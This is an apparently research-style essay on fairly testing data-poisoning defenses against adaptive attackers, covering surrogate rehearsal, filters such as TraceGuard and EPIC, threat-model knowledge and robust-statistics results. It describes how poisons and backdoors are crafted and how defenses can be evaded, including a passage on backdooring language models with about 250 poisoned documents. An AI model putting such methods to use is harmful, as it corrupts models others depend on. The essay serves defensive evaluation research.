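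The defender needs to specify how the defense's settings are chosen from the data, because otherwise the evaluator has nothing definite to give the attacker. "We tuned the threshold for good performance" is too vague, and so is a promise to look at the data and respond sensibly. How much of this information a fair test should give the attacker is a separate question. If the defender wants a person to choose the settings, the evaluator can include one in the test, give them the poisoned data without telling them what is wrong with it, and let them choose.

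The evaluator has to rerun the full procedure for selecting the defense's settings on every poisoned dataset. Reusing settings from the clean data tests a different pipeline, which may be weaker or stronger than the real one. Two attackers are worth testing on the real pipeline, one who assumes the clean settings and one who recomputes them for each candidate poison. If only the second succeeds, the defense was relying on the attacker assuming the wrong settings.

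## Attacking without access to the final model

A poisoner can know the whole defended pipeline, including the rule that sets each threshold, and still not have the trained model. They have to compute gradients and test candidate poisons on surrogate models, so an attack may fail because the surrogate was a poor match for the final model rather than because the defense works.

### Rehearsing the attack

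An attacker who knows how a defense works can proceed as follows:

1. Collect data that resembles the victim's, and copy the victim's pipeline, including the defense.
2. Train one or more surrogates with that pipeline.
3. Craft poisons using the surrogates' gradients.
4. Add the poisons to the data and run the whole pipeline again with new seeds, to see how often the attack works.
5. Go back to step 3 if it works too rarely, and otherwise submit the poisons.

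In step 4, the attacker rehearses the attack by training models on the finished poisons, as the victim will. The surrogates from step 2 may never have trained on those poisons.

Suppose the attacker knows the clean data and the pipeline exactly and lacks only the seed. The rehearsal models and the victim's model then come from the same distribution. If the attack works in 40 of 50 rehearsals, the attacker can expect it to work about 80% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They then have most of what an evasion attacker has, except that they can't know how the victim's training run will turn out. But if their data or training settings differ from the victim's, running more rehearsals will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error caused by the mismatch.

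In some attacks, the attacker also has to keep training the surrogate while designing the poisons. Lu and colleagues alternate between updating the poisons and updating a surrogate that trains on them. Their attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 2.79 points with 20 surrogate updates for each poison update, by 2.38 points with one, and by only 0.05 points with none. Gradient matching, by contrast, works with a surrogate whose weights stay fixed.

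### Poisons made for one model and used on another

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of model. They made poisons with each of three surrogates and trained all three kinds of model on the results. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: small neural network | Victim: convolutional network |
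| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Small neural network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poisons made with logistic regression hardly affected the two networks, but those made with the convolutional network worked on all the models and damaged logistic regression more than the poisons designed for it. So the attacker who used the target model hadn't found the worst attack on it. An evaluator who tries only a surrogate that matches the target can understate the danger, so it's worth trying a few others.

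Rehearsing an attack takes less compute with less data or shorter training, but both shortcuts can give misleading results. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even though the proportion of poisons stayed at 3%. One of them had looked effective in earlier work with 1,000 training images, but it lowered a neural network's accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points on the full MNIST training set.

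A short training run can also make an attacker underestimate a poison. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, trained undefended networks on 100 published datasets that other researchers had poisoned by gradient matching. The attack succeeded on 25% of the datasets after 40 epochs of training and on 45% after 200. An attacker who rehearsed with 40 epochs could have abandoned poisons that would have worked on a victim who trained for 200.

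The problem is greatest for language models, because few attackers can afford to pre-train a large one even once. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) has encouraging results for such an attacker. Its experiments used models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with larger models trained on more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce degraded text after a trigger. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, averaged over 300 prompts and three training seeds.

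A fixed number of poisoned documents was about equally effective at every model size. As few as 250 could backdoor even the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker who rehearsed on a small model and kept the number of documents the same would have predicted the result well. Keeping the poisoned share of the data the same would have led the attacker to prepare over 5,000 documents when 250 were enough.

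The claim that rehearsal on small models works in general is an inference. Degraded text is a simple behavior to teach, and subtler behaviors might depend more on model size. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. A defense may not scale predictably even if the attack does.

### Choosing the best poison without hindsight

In an evasion test, the evaluator counts an image as broken if any of several attacks works on it, because a real attacker could try them all on the finished model. An evaluator who applied the same rule to poisoning might make five poisoned datasets for one target, train a victim model on each, and count the target as broken if any of the five models misclassifies it. But a real poisoner submits one dataset and gets one model, so they can't choose among datasets after seeing which model each would produce.

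The attacker can still choose a different poison for each target, as long as they use surrogate models to choose it. Suppose one candidate poison in four succeeds 80% of the time, and the others succeed 10% of the time. Suppose also that the attacker makes five candidates and that the surrogates behave like the victim model.

| How the attacker chooses among the five | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
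| At random | 27.5% |
| By rehearsing each one ten times | about 63% |
| After training a victim on each | 80% |

The attacker has a 76% chance of making at least one good poison and can almost always identify it with ten rehearsals, which gives the 63% figure. The 80% figure assumes that attacks on the five victims succeed or fail independently, and no real attacker could reach it.

As before, let $S(p)$ be the average success of poison $p$ over seeds, and let $s(p,r)$ be 1 if it succeeds with seed $r$ and 0 if it fails. If $\hat p$ is the candidate that did best in rehearsal, then

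$$S(\hat p) \;\le\; \max_p S(p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_p s(p,r)\Big].$$

The evaluator should report the left-hand quantity, measured on new victims, rather than the winner's rehearsal score, because the attacker may have picked the winner partly for its luck. Better rehearsals bring the left-hand quantity closer to the middle one, but no amount of rehearsal can raise it beyond the middle one to reach the right-hand one. This rule is an inference from the order of events, not an established convention in poisoning research.

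### An attacker who copies the defense

Geiping and colleagues ran one of the more careful adaptive tests of a poisoning defense on their own method, which simulates attacks during training. In each batch, every image has a 75% chance of becoming a simulated poison, and the rest serve as stand-in targets. The defender alters the simulated poisons with five steps of gradient matching, while the real attack takes 250. The defender needs fewer steps partly because they have the actual network at its current stage of training, while the attacker has only a surrogate.

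The strongest adaptation found was to retrain the surrogate with the victim's defense, which gives the attacker a better estimate of the target's gradient in the victim model.

Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defense inside the crafting process, so that its simulated attack altered the images while the attacker was optimizing them. This weakened the attack, even though it seems like a more thorough adaptation. They attribute the result to gradient masking, meaning that the extra random changes left the attacker without a useful direction for improving the poisons. They compare it to evasion, where adding further perturbations while crafting an adversarial example also weakens the attack.

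A poisoner might improve the failed variant by averaging over many runs of the simulated attack at each step. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of averaging against randomized defenses. So the variant's failure isn't evidence that the defense works, and Geiping and colleagues were right to rely on the stronger version.

With the retrained surrogate, gradient matching succeeded in none of 20 trials, compared with 90% of trials without the defense. Each trial had a randomly chosen target and its own poisoned dataset and model. If the true success rate against the defense were $q$, the chance of seeing no success in 20 independent trials would be $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

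$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

The limit of about 14% given earlier holds at 95% confidence. The 20 failed trials don't rule out a success rate of 10%, since an attack with that rate would fail all 20 about 12% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 failures without a success to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Even 14% would be a large improvement on 90%, so the defense clearly works against this attack. The calculation doesn't cover untried attacks.

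### A strong defense or a poor surrogate

A surrogate trained with the same defense still has different weights from the victim. If defended networks vary more from run to run than ordinary ones do, poisons crafted on one defended network would work less well on another, even if an attacker with access to a defended network's weights could poison it as easily as an ordinary one. The attack would fail because the surrogate was too different from the victim, and it might succeed with a better surrogate.

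In Geiping and colleagues' transfer experiments, the defender starts from a pretrained feature extractor and retrains only the last layer. The attacker knows the defended extractor exactly, so there is no gap between it and a surrogate. Two attacks that make the poisons' features resemble the target's always succeeded against undefended networks. When the defender simulated the attack being used, one succeeded in 10% of trials and the other in 15%. Neither ever succeeded when the defender simulated gradient matching.

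In a variation on this setting, the defender used the defended extractor but retrained the last layer normally. One of the two attacks then succeeded 20% of the time, so most of the protection came from the extractor.

A poor surrogate can't explain these failures, so they are good evidence that the defended features are hard to attack, at least with these methods. They don't show why gradient matching failed when the victim trained from scratch, where the attacker had no access to the extractor or anything else from the victim's run.

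An evaluator could investigate that case by measuring the attacker's objective. In gradient matching, this is the alignment between the poisons' gradient and the target's gradient under the wrong label. If the alignment is high on the defended surrogate but low on other defended networks, the poisons don't transfer. If it is low even on the surrogate, either the optimizer failed or the defense makes good poisons scarce. Trying more steps, restarts and averaging would help distinguish these two explanations.

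The evaluator could also weaken the defense until the attack starts to work. Yang and colleagues compared settings of Geiping and colleagues' defense on 20 datasets poisoned by gradient matching. The attack's success rate was 90% without the defense, and it fell to 35%, 10% and 0% as the fraction of each batch used for simulated poisons rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues don't describe the attacker retraining the surrogate with the defense.

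At the strongest setting, these poisons and Geiping and colleagues' adapted ones both scored zero, so that comparison can't show whether the adaptation helped. An improvement could show up at the weakest setting. If retraining the surrogate raised success there from 35% to 70%, we would know that the adaptation works, and a zero at the strongest setting would be more convincing. If success rose only to 36%, the adapted surrogate would be in doubt.

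Evaluators can also check an attack by raising the poisoning budget, much as they allow unlimited distortion in evasion. If success rises with the budget, the attack has at least some effect on the defended network. If success stays at zero whatever the budget, the evaluator should look for a fault in the attack. Geiping and colleagues raised the share of poisoned data as far as 10%, where the attacker alters every image in one class, and reported that the defense still reduced the attack's success.

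### Hidden poisons that no longer work

An attacker can also adapt the poisons too far, hiding them so well that they lose their effect. An evaluator can check for this by training on the same adapted poisons with and without the defense. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a filter that removes suspicious examples from image-text datasets.

TraceGuard looks for signs that many examples push the model toward the same behavior. It checks, for instance, whether an unusual phrase recurs and whether images with similar captions look alike. It ranks the examples by six such features and uses the agreement among the rankings to decide which examples to remove and how many. Across 19 attacks that weren't designed against it, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

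TraceGuard uses only the data and public encoders, not the victim's model, so an attacker who has the rest of the data can run it on candidate poisons and see which ones it removes. This reduces some of the uncertainty that poisoners usually face, but they still need a training run to find out what the surviving poisons do. In one of the 19 attacks, for example, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons, and the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter.

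Li and colleagues then let the attacker adapt with full knowledge of the filter. The attacker could reword the text that the poisons share so that no phrase recurred as often, change each pixel by up to 8 levels so that an image's neighbors agreed better with its caption's neighbors, or do both. The table shows two of the attacks, with success rates averaged over three training seeds.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
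| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.40% | 4.20% |
| BadCLIP++, images changed and four wordings | 1% | 8.07% | 10.20% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.46% | 1.55% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.67% | 33.88% | 16.49% |

The filter missed 99% of the adapted BadCLIP++ poisons, and the attack was already weak without the filter. Someone who saw only the 10.20% result, and not the test without the filter, might conclude that the filter had withstood an adaptive attack.

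Li and colleagues suggest that hiding the poisons may make them less effective, but say that this needn't hold for every adaptation. The images were changed to satisfy the filter while staying close to the target text. As they describe it, the optimization didn't include training a surrogate model to check whether the backdoor still worked. An attacker who included this step might find poisons that are both hidden and effective.

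Text-Guided Backdoor suggests this is possible. With two wordings, the filter's detection fell from 100% to 12.67%, and average success without the filter was about 7 points higher than for the original attack. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker evaded detection without losing effectiveness. But the adapted attack's success varied widely over the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 18.91 points. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the adapted attack may be weaker or stronger than the original.

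The evidence that the filter is vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that attacks can evade it without becoming less effective. Li and colleagues tried seven adapted versions of Text-Guided Backdoor, and all of them succeeded at least 11.88% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.55% for the original. Without the filter, however, six of the seven had lower average success than the original.

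Rehearsing an attack against this filter also depends on having the right data. TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison in the original dataset, where poisons made up about 0.3% of the examples, judging by the removal figures. In a separate test with resampled data, Li and colleagues tried four nonzero poisoning rates below 5%, and TraceGuard caught no poisons at any of them. An attacker who rehearsed on a different sample could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the poisons would survive.

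Testing adapted poisons without the defense works well for filters, because the victim trains the same way on whatever data remain. The results are harder to interpret when the defense changes the training itself. Poisons crafted on one of Geiping and colleagues' defended networks might fail on an ordinary network only because the attacker prepared them for a different network.

### When nobody runs the adaptive attack

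Yang and colleagues propose a defense called EPIC, based on the finding that an attack depends mostly on a few of its poisons. Of the 500 gradient-matching poisons they examined for a network trained from scratch, about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed, and it failed without them. As training proceeds, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their class and from one another.

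Every few epochs, EPIC picks a set of representative examples in each class and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other examples assigned to it. On the 100 published datasets, with 200 epochs of training, EPIC lowered the attack's success rate from 45% to 1% and test accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%.

Yang and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker knowledge of the defense, but the published poisons predate EPIC, so the 1% doesn't measure an adaptive attack. They discuss adaptive attacks but don't test one. They say the attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together, and that optimizing for this throughout training would be prohibitive and might weaken the attack. They think starting from similar images wouldn't be enough, because the loss is too irregular. They suggest searching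 for starting images whose poisons do cluster as future work.

They may be right about the difficulty, but they didn't run the attack, so "prohibitive" is a prediction. Athalye and colleagues wouldn't call a defense robust just because attacking it takes a lot of resources. The prediction also looks less safe given Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison attack, which already optimizes poisons over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. An attacker could add a term that rewards poisons for having similar gradients at each stage.

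A simpler way may be to submit several copies of each poison, which is how Koh and colleagues got past a nearest-neighbor filter. If the attacker may add images, they could find the 40 or so effective poisons in rehearsal and submit about 12 copies of each within the same budget of 500. Identical images with the same label have the same gradient at any given weights. One copy could therefore serve as a representative and the others would join it, so EPIC would keep them all.

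This would be easy to try, but it might not work. Random crops could move the copies' gradients apart, and the defender could delete duplicates. Yang and colleagues' threat model also allows only small changes to existing images, which would rule out exact copies in most datasets.

### When the attacker gets feedback

The poisoner lacks feedback mainly because the victim trains once on data collected beforehand. Some victims keep learning instead. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, study a classifier that updates its weights a little after every new example:

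$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the loss on the example $(x_t, y_t)$. In the more realistic of the two settings, the attacker knows the examples so far and can add poisons only at certain positions. If the attacker also knows the starting weights and the learning rate, they can compute $\theta_t$ exactly, because the update involves no hidden randomness. They can then design the next poison for the current model.

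For example, suppose the model is a single number that moves a tenth of the way toward each new example, and the attacker wants it to reach 5. If they know it is at 4.6, they submit 8.6 and it moves to 5. If they wrongly believe it is at 4.0, they submit 14 and it moves to 5.54. With feedback, they could correct that mistake in the next step.

In the other setting, the attacker knows the whole stream of clean examples in advance and can insert poisons anywhere. Wang and colleagues analyze a simple attack that recomputes the model after each poison and chooses the next one to move the model toward the weights the attacker wants. They prove that if the defense only limits the size of the inputs, the number of poisons needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so each halving of the allowed error takes only a fixed number of extra poisons.

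But an attacker who knows the current model can still fail. Wang and colleagues also prove that some filters make the attacker's target unreachable with any number of poisons, because no permitted combination of examples moves the model toward it. In their experiments, defenses worked well when the classes were easy to tell apart and less well on harder problems. If an online attack fails even though the attacker knows the model exactly, that is better evidence for the defense than the failure of an attack based on a guessed surrogate.

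In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates and sends out the new model. A malicious participant therefore receives the real weights in every round and can compute gradients through them. But they can't see what the other participants will contribute next, so they don't know which model their poison will help produce.

When a company retrains its model periodically, an attacker may be able to query the deployed model but not see its weights. Because that model came from the company's real data and pipeline, the attacker can use it to check whether earlier poisons worked as often as they did in rehearsals on surrogate models, and adjust the surrogates before the next round of training. An evaluation of such an attacker should state how many rounds and queries it allowed, because success rates after one round and after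 five aren't comparable.

Backdoors can offer feedback even when training happens only once, because the attacker chooses the triggered input after the model exists. If they can query the model, they can try a larger sticker or a different position until one works. They choose the poison $p$ before training and the trigger $t$ afterward, so their problem is

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_t\; s(p,t,r)\Big],$$

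where $s(p,t,r)$ is 1 if the trigger works on the model trained with seed $r$. Choosing the best trigger for each finished model is legitimate here, while choosing the best poison for each finished model would still be hindsight. Suppose one sticker works on half of the models that training might produce and another works on the other half. An attacker who must commit to a sticker beforehand succeeds 50% of the time, while one who can test both on the deployed model always succeeds.

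Searching for a trigger by trial and error assumes that failed attempts carry little risk for the attacker, which may be true of a website but not of a guarded entrance. The evaluator also has to run the same search on a model trained on clean data, because a large enough sticker can fool an unpoisoned model. If the search succeeds 95% of the time on poisoned models and 60% on clean ones, the poison has added only 35 percentage points.

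## What a fair adaptive poisoner should be allowed to know

For evasion, Carlini and colleagues say the attacker should know everything except a small secret that the defender can easily replace. This rule is harder to apply to poisoning because part of that information doesn't exist yet when the poisoner acts, and few real attackers could obtain some of the rest.

More knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well. Suppose the attacker knows $K$, and a method $a$ turns that knowledge into poisons. With $s=1$ for a successful attack and $s=0$ for a failed one, the best method succeeds with probability

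$$V(K)=\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(a(K),r)\big],$$

averaged over the training seed $r$ and anything else that is random. If $K'$ includes all of $K$ and something more, then $V(K')\ge V(K)$, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. Geiping and colleagues rely on this when they argue that hiding more from the attacker can only help their defense.

The inequality holds for the best possible attacker but not for every actual attack. Lu and colleagues, for example, damaged logistic regression more with poisons made for a convolutional network than with poisons made for logistic regression. An evaluator who gives the attacker more information should therefore still run the less informed attacks, and report whichever attack does best.

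### What exists when the attacker acts

| What the attacker might know | What kind of thing it is | What happens if the evaluator grants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense algorithm | A design choice that is likely to leak | The attacker can aim at the defense |
| Rule for choosing settings | A design choice that is likely to leak | The attacker can predict the settings that each candidate poison would produce |
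| Final settings | A design choice if constant, nonexistent if they depend on the data | Values from clean data may mislead the attacker |
| Architecture | A design choice that is likely to leak | Surrogates behave more like the victim |
| Public pre-trained weights | Already public | The attacker can work with the victim's real features |
| Clean training data | Sometimes public, otherwise a secret that is hard to replace | Rehearsals become more accurate |
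| The defender's trusted data | A secret that the defender can replace at some cost | The attacker can test poisons against the examples that the defender will use |
| Training seed | A secret that the defender can replace for free | The attacker can choose a poison that works on one run by luck |
| Final model | Nonexistent if the victim trains from scratch | The attack no longer matches what a poisoner can do |

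A fair adaptive poisoner should clearly be allowed to know the defense algorithm and the rule for choosing its settings. A defense taken from a published paper is already public, and a company that invents its own would have to replace it after a leak. Attackers can often guess the architecture too. Abad and colleagues found that researchers mostly test backdoor defenses on ResNets, a family of image networks, so guessing a ResNet would often have been correct in those tests.

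If the defender downloads pre-trained weights from a public repository, the attacker can download them too. A company could train its own feature extractor and keep it private, but the extractor would be a poor secret by the standards of cryptography, because the company would have to train another one if it leaked.

It is harder to decide whether the attacker should know the clean training data. An attacker can scrape the same public photos as the victim, but may have no access to a hospital's private records. If those records leak, the hospital can't replace them with other patients' records. An attacker without them might still collect similar records elsewhere, so it's hard to know in advance how much secrecy protects the victim. The evaluator can measure this by running the same attack twice, once with the victim's exact data and once with a separate sample from the same source.

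The evaluator has to decide separately whether the attacker can read the defender's trusted data and whether they can change it. A defense that relies on trusted examples isn't meant to work if an attacker has changed them. Reading them leaves the defense's assumption intact, so it is reasonable to test the defense against an attacker who has only read them. The defender can also vet a large pool of examples and draw some at random once the poison is in the collected data, which makes the draw as secret as the training seed.

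If the victim trains from scratch, the evaluator can't give the attacker the final model in advance, as in white-box evasion, because the weights depend on the poisons. A model trained on clean data would only be a very good surrogate. Showing the attacker the exact weights that each candidate poison would produce is the same as granting the training procedure, the data and the seed together.

Cinà and colleagues add the test data to the list of things an attacker might know, and note that some attacks depend on it. A targeted poisoner chooses the target, so it is usually fair to assume they know that test input. But someone who wants a scanner to pass a particular bag may only have their own photo of the bag, which could look different from the scanner's image.

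Researchers disagree about how much of the list to grant, and there are reasonable arguments for three quite different answers.

### Granting the procedure but not the random draws

Geiping and colleagues test their own defense against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure but "can neither influence training nor intercept random factors". They call this a near worst-case analysis.

The argument for this approach is that researchers who publish a defense can't predict which design choices will leak from the companies that adopt it. If the defense still works after every design choice has leaked, a company only has to keep its random draws secret, which is easy because a computer can generate new ones for every training run.

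Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, assume attackers who seem to know even more. These "strong white-box attackers" know, "at least partially", the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. They make their poisons offline and have no control over training.

What an attacker can know about the victim's parameters depends on when the attacker adds the poisons. In one case that Hong and colleagues consider, the attacker adds them when the victim updates a trained model, whose parameters already exist. In the other, the attacker adds them at the start of training, before the final parameters exist. This second attacker is called "white-box" but can't know much more than the attacker in Geiping and colleagues' test.

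Hong and colleagues' defense limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to it, so no single example can move the weights far. It halved the damage from an attack that flips labels at random and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison. Targeted attackers who could use several poisons needed more of them. The defense did little against the indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues describe as strong but unrealistic.

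They do accept that this failure exposes a limit of their defense. But if a threat model grants the attacker strong knowledge in order to test the worst case, it's awkward to discount a successful attack on the grounds that real attackers couldn't carry it out. The evaluator should decide what is realistic before seeing which attacks work.

Knowledge the evaluator gives the attacker also has no effect unless the attack uses it. Hong and colleagues tested the defense with attacks from earlier papers. Geiping and colleagues point to later work in which the attacker, while making the poisons, modifies the gradients the same way the defense does during training. An attacker who knows the defense should at least try this.

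One objection is that a real attacker rarely has every training image and the exact learning rate. If researchers insist on stopping an attacker who does, they may reject defenses that take little compute and would work in practice, or accept lower accuracy to stop attacks that nobody could carry out. Cinà and colleagues concede that white-box attacks don't always represent practical cases, but find them particularly helpful for evaluating defenses.

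I think the objection applies more to how people interpret a failed test than to the test itself. If a fully informed attacker beats a defense, the evaluator can remove one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time and repeat the attack. Suppose the attack's success rate falls from 80% to 10% when the attacker no longer has the exact training data. The defense may then be useful to a hospital with private records, but not to a company that trains on public photos.

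### Granting only what real attackers could have

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) warn in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. Their example is a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, but the company collects its training data privately from customers' computers. Some of the detector's features are well known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as a program's reputation score. An attacker could therefore know some parts of the system but not others, and neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes that partial knowledge.

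Their framework, FAIL, describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including the trained parameters.
- Instances: which labeled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

For each dimension, the evaluator answers questions about the application, such as whether the training set is partly public and what side effects changing a feature would have. The framework does not list the training seed or the defender's trusted data separately, so anyone testing poisoning would have to add them.

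Leverage, meaning what an attacker can change, can matter as much as what the attacker knows. One system that Suciu and colleagues tested uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities hackers will exploit. An attacker can post misleading tweets about known vulnerabilities, but even one who knows the whole system can't add new vulnerabilities to the databases or change the official records.

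Attackers may also have no control over labels. Suciu and colleagues made poisons for an Android malware detector by adding features of a malicious app to harmless apps. They submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs and supplies the detector's labels. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 10,536 kept the harmless label.

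The framework also separates defenses that make an attack harder from those that keep something secret. Defenses that rely on secrecy provide the strongest argument for testing against attackers with realistic knowledge. If a defense works by hiding some features, an evaluator who reveals them to the attacker disables the defense before testing it.

Secrecy can greatly weaken an attack. Suciu and colleagues tested an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, and an attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. Another attacker trained a surrogate on images without their borders, which removed about a third of the pixels. This attacker fooled the surrogate 67% of the time but the victim only 3%. We can't assume that secrecy would weaken poisoning as much, but the result shows how much an attacker who lacks some features can overestimate an attack's success.

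The trouble is that the people proposing the defense often decide what is realistic. Suciu and colleagues give the example of RONI ("Reject on Negative Impact"), a defense that measures how much each suspicious training example lowers the model's performance and discards the worst ones. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know the training set.

The paper's own attack, StingRay, gets past RONI without access to the secret training set. The attacker starts with examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants, and changes a few features to bring them closer to the target. The attacker then tests each poison on their own data and discards any that does too much harm by itself. The remaining poisons cause the error only in combination, which RONI doesn't detect because it checks them one at a time.

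Suciu and colleagues address the problem of choosing a realistic attacker by testing many. An evaluator can vary one dimension of the attacker at a time and report how the success rate changes, so that readers can look up the attacker they expect to face. This works only if the evaluator includes attackers who know a lot, because information that can realistically be assumed secret today may leak next year, and a company can't easily replace a secret feature its detector depends on.

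### One stealthy attack for every defense

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano et al., January 2026) takes a third approach. Its attacker doesn't know the defense, so the paper tests every defense against the same kind of attack, which is meant to do damage without standing out.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may be weaker than one designed for a particular defense, but they give several reasons for not tailoring it. Defenses rely on different assumptions. DUTI, for instance, needs a small set of trusted examples, while TRIM doesn't. A real attacker may not know which defense the victim uses. Even an attacker who does know may find the exact boundary between accepted and rejected examples too complicated to optimize against.

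The models in the study predict a number, such as the price of a house. The attacker chooses poisons $D_p$ to maximize

$$\alpha\, L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p),$$

where $L$ is the trained model's error on validation data and $R$ is the risk of detection. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha$ near 0 almost only about stealth. Before combining the two terms, the attacker rescales them so that neither dominates.

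To define $R$, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fit a line to the clean data and measure $\sigma$, the typical distance of clean points from it. They then multiply the poisons' error relative to a line $\sigma$ higher by their error relative to a line $\sigma$ lower. For a single poison at a vertical distance $u$ from the clean line, this is proportional to

$$(u-\sigma)^2(u+\sigma)^2 = (u^2-\sigma^2)^2.$$

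The risk is zero when the poison is exactly $\sigma$ from the line, about as far as an ordinary noisy point. A poison at $3\sigma$ has 64 times the risk of one on the line.

A defense's gain is the reduction in the model's test error, as a percentage of the error without a defense. If the error were 0.20 without a defense and 0.25 with one, the gain would be −25%. When the attack was almost entirely stealthy, with $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the defenses had negative gains, so users would have had lower test error without them.

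TRIM shows how this can happen. It looks for the part of the data that a line fits best and discards the rest. If the poisons lie close to the clean points, TRIM still has to discard some points, and these may be clean ones that happen to be noisy. In one artificial example, it removed several clean points and none of the poisons, and the resulting line was further from the correct one than the line fitted without TRIM.

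The advantage of this approach is that when an attack succeeds, nobody can blame the defense's failure on the attacker having inside information. A single attack that beats several defenses also suggests that they share a weakness, in this case their reliance on detecting outliers, which the attacker didn't produce.

But if a defense survives, we learn much less. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their new defense, BayesClean, against the same attack. BayesClean estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects points outside a band around those predictions. It did better than most other defenses when poisons made up more than 20 to 30% of the data, but the attacker had not designed the poisons to get past it.

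An attacker who knew about BayesClean could try to keep the poisons inside its band. They might also widen the band, since Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that poisons can increase the model's estimated uncertainty. The general attack could still serve as a first test that every defense has to pass, followed by a tailored attack on the defenses that pass it.

### What "adaptive" means in statistics

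In robust statistics, which studies how to learn from partly corrupted data, "adaptive" has a different meaning. The adversary there always knows the algorithm, and is called adaptive if they also see the particular examples that the algorithm will receive.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, compare the two cases. An oblivious adversary changes the distribution from which the examples come, within some budget, and the algorithm then receives a random sample from the changed distribution. An adaptive adversary waits for a clean sample, looks at it and changes it. If both adversaries can only add examples, the oblivious one replaces the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with

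$$\widehat{\mathcal{D}} = (1-\eta)\,\mathcal{D} + \eta\,\mathcal{E},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of corrupted examples and $\mathcal{E}$ is any distribution the adversary likes. The adaptive one chooses the added examples after seeing the clean ones. Blanc and colleagues note that security researchers commonly call this adaptive version data poisoning.

A poisoner can therefore be adaptive in the security sense and oblivious in the statistical sense. Such a poisoner knows the full defense and what kind of data the victim collects, but not which examples the victim has. The question of whether to give the poisoner the clean training data is close to the one these statisticians study.

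Seeing the sample can make a large difference. Blanc and colleagues describe an algorithm that counts the heads in a series of fair coin flips and accepts if the number is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 flips and the adversary can corrupt 1% of them. An oblivious adversary can make the coin slightly unfair, but the chance of acceptance stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and reach the nearest multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 flips, so the algorithm always accepts.

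The defender can remove this advantage by collecting more flips than the algorithm needs and running it on a random subset. If the adversary has to make the changes before the defender draws the subset, they no longer know how many heads the algorithm will count.

Blanc and colleagues proved that such subsampling works for any algorithm when the adversary can only add examples. They also showed that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages don't need subsampling. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) extended the subsampling result to every type of corruption in their framework. They concluded that keeping a dataset private doesn't make learning much more robust than making it public.

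That conclusion seems to support giving the poisoner the clean data, but it has conditions. The oblivious adversary in these proofs knows the clean distribution exactly, which a real attacker without the data probably doesn't. The defender also has to subsample, and may need far more data. To replace an algorithm that uses $n$ examples, the proof requires a number of examples that grows as $n^4$. For $n = 50{,}000$, that's about $6 \times 10^{18}$, before multiplying by other factors. A smaller number might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

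Some increase in the number of examples is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different values a distribution can produce when all are equally likely. If there could be up to a million values, about 1,000 examples (ignoring smaller factors) are enough against an oblivious adversary who removes data, but the algorithm needs about a million against an adaptive one. With few examples, the main clue is how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can remove the repeats.

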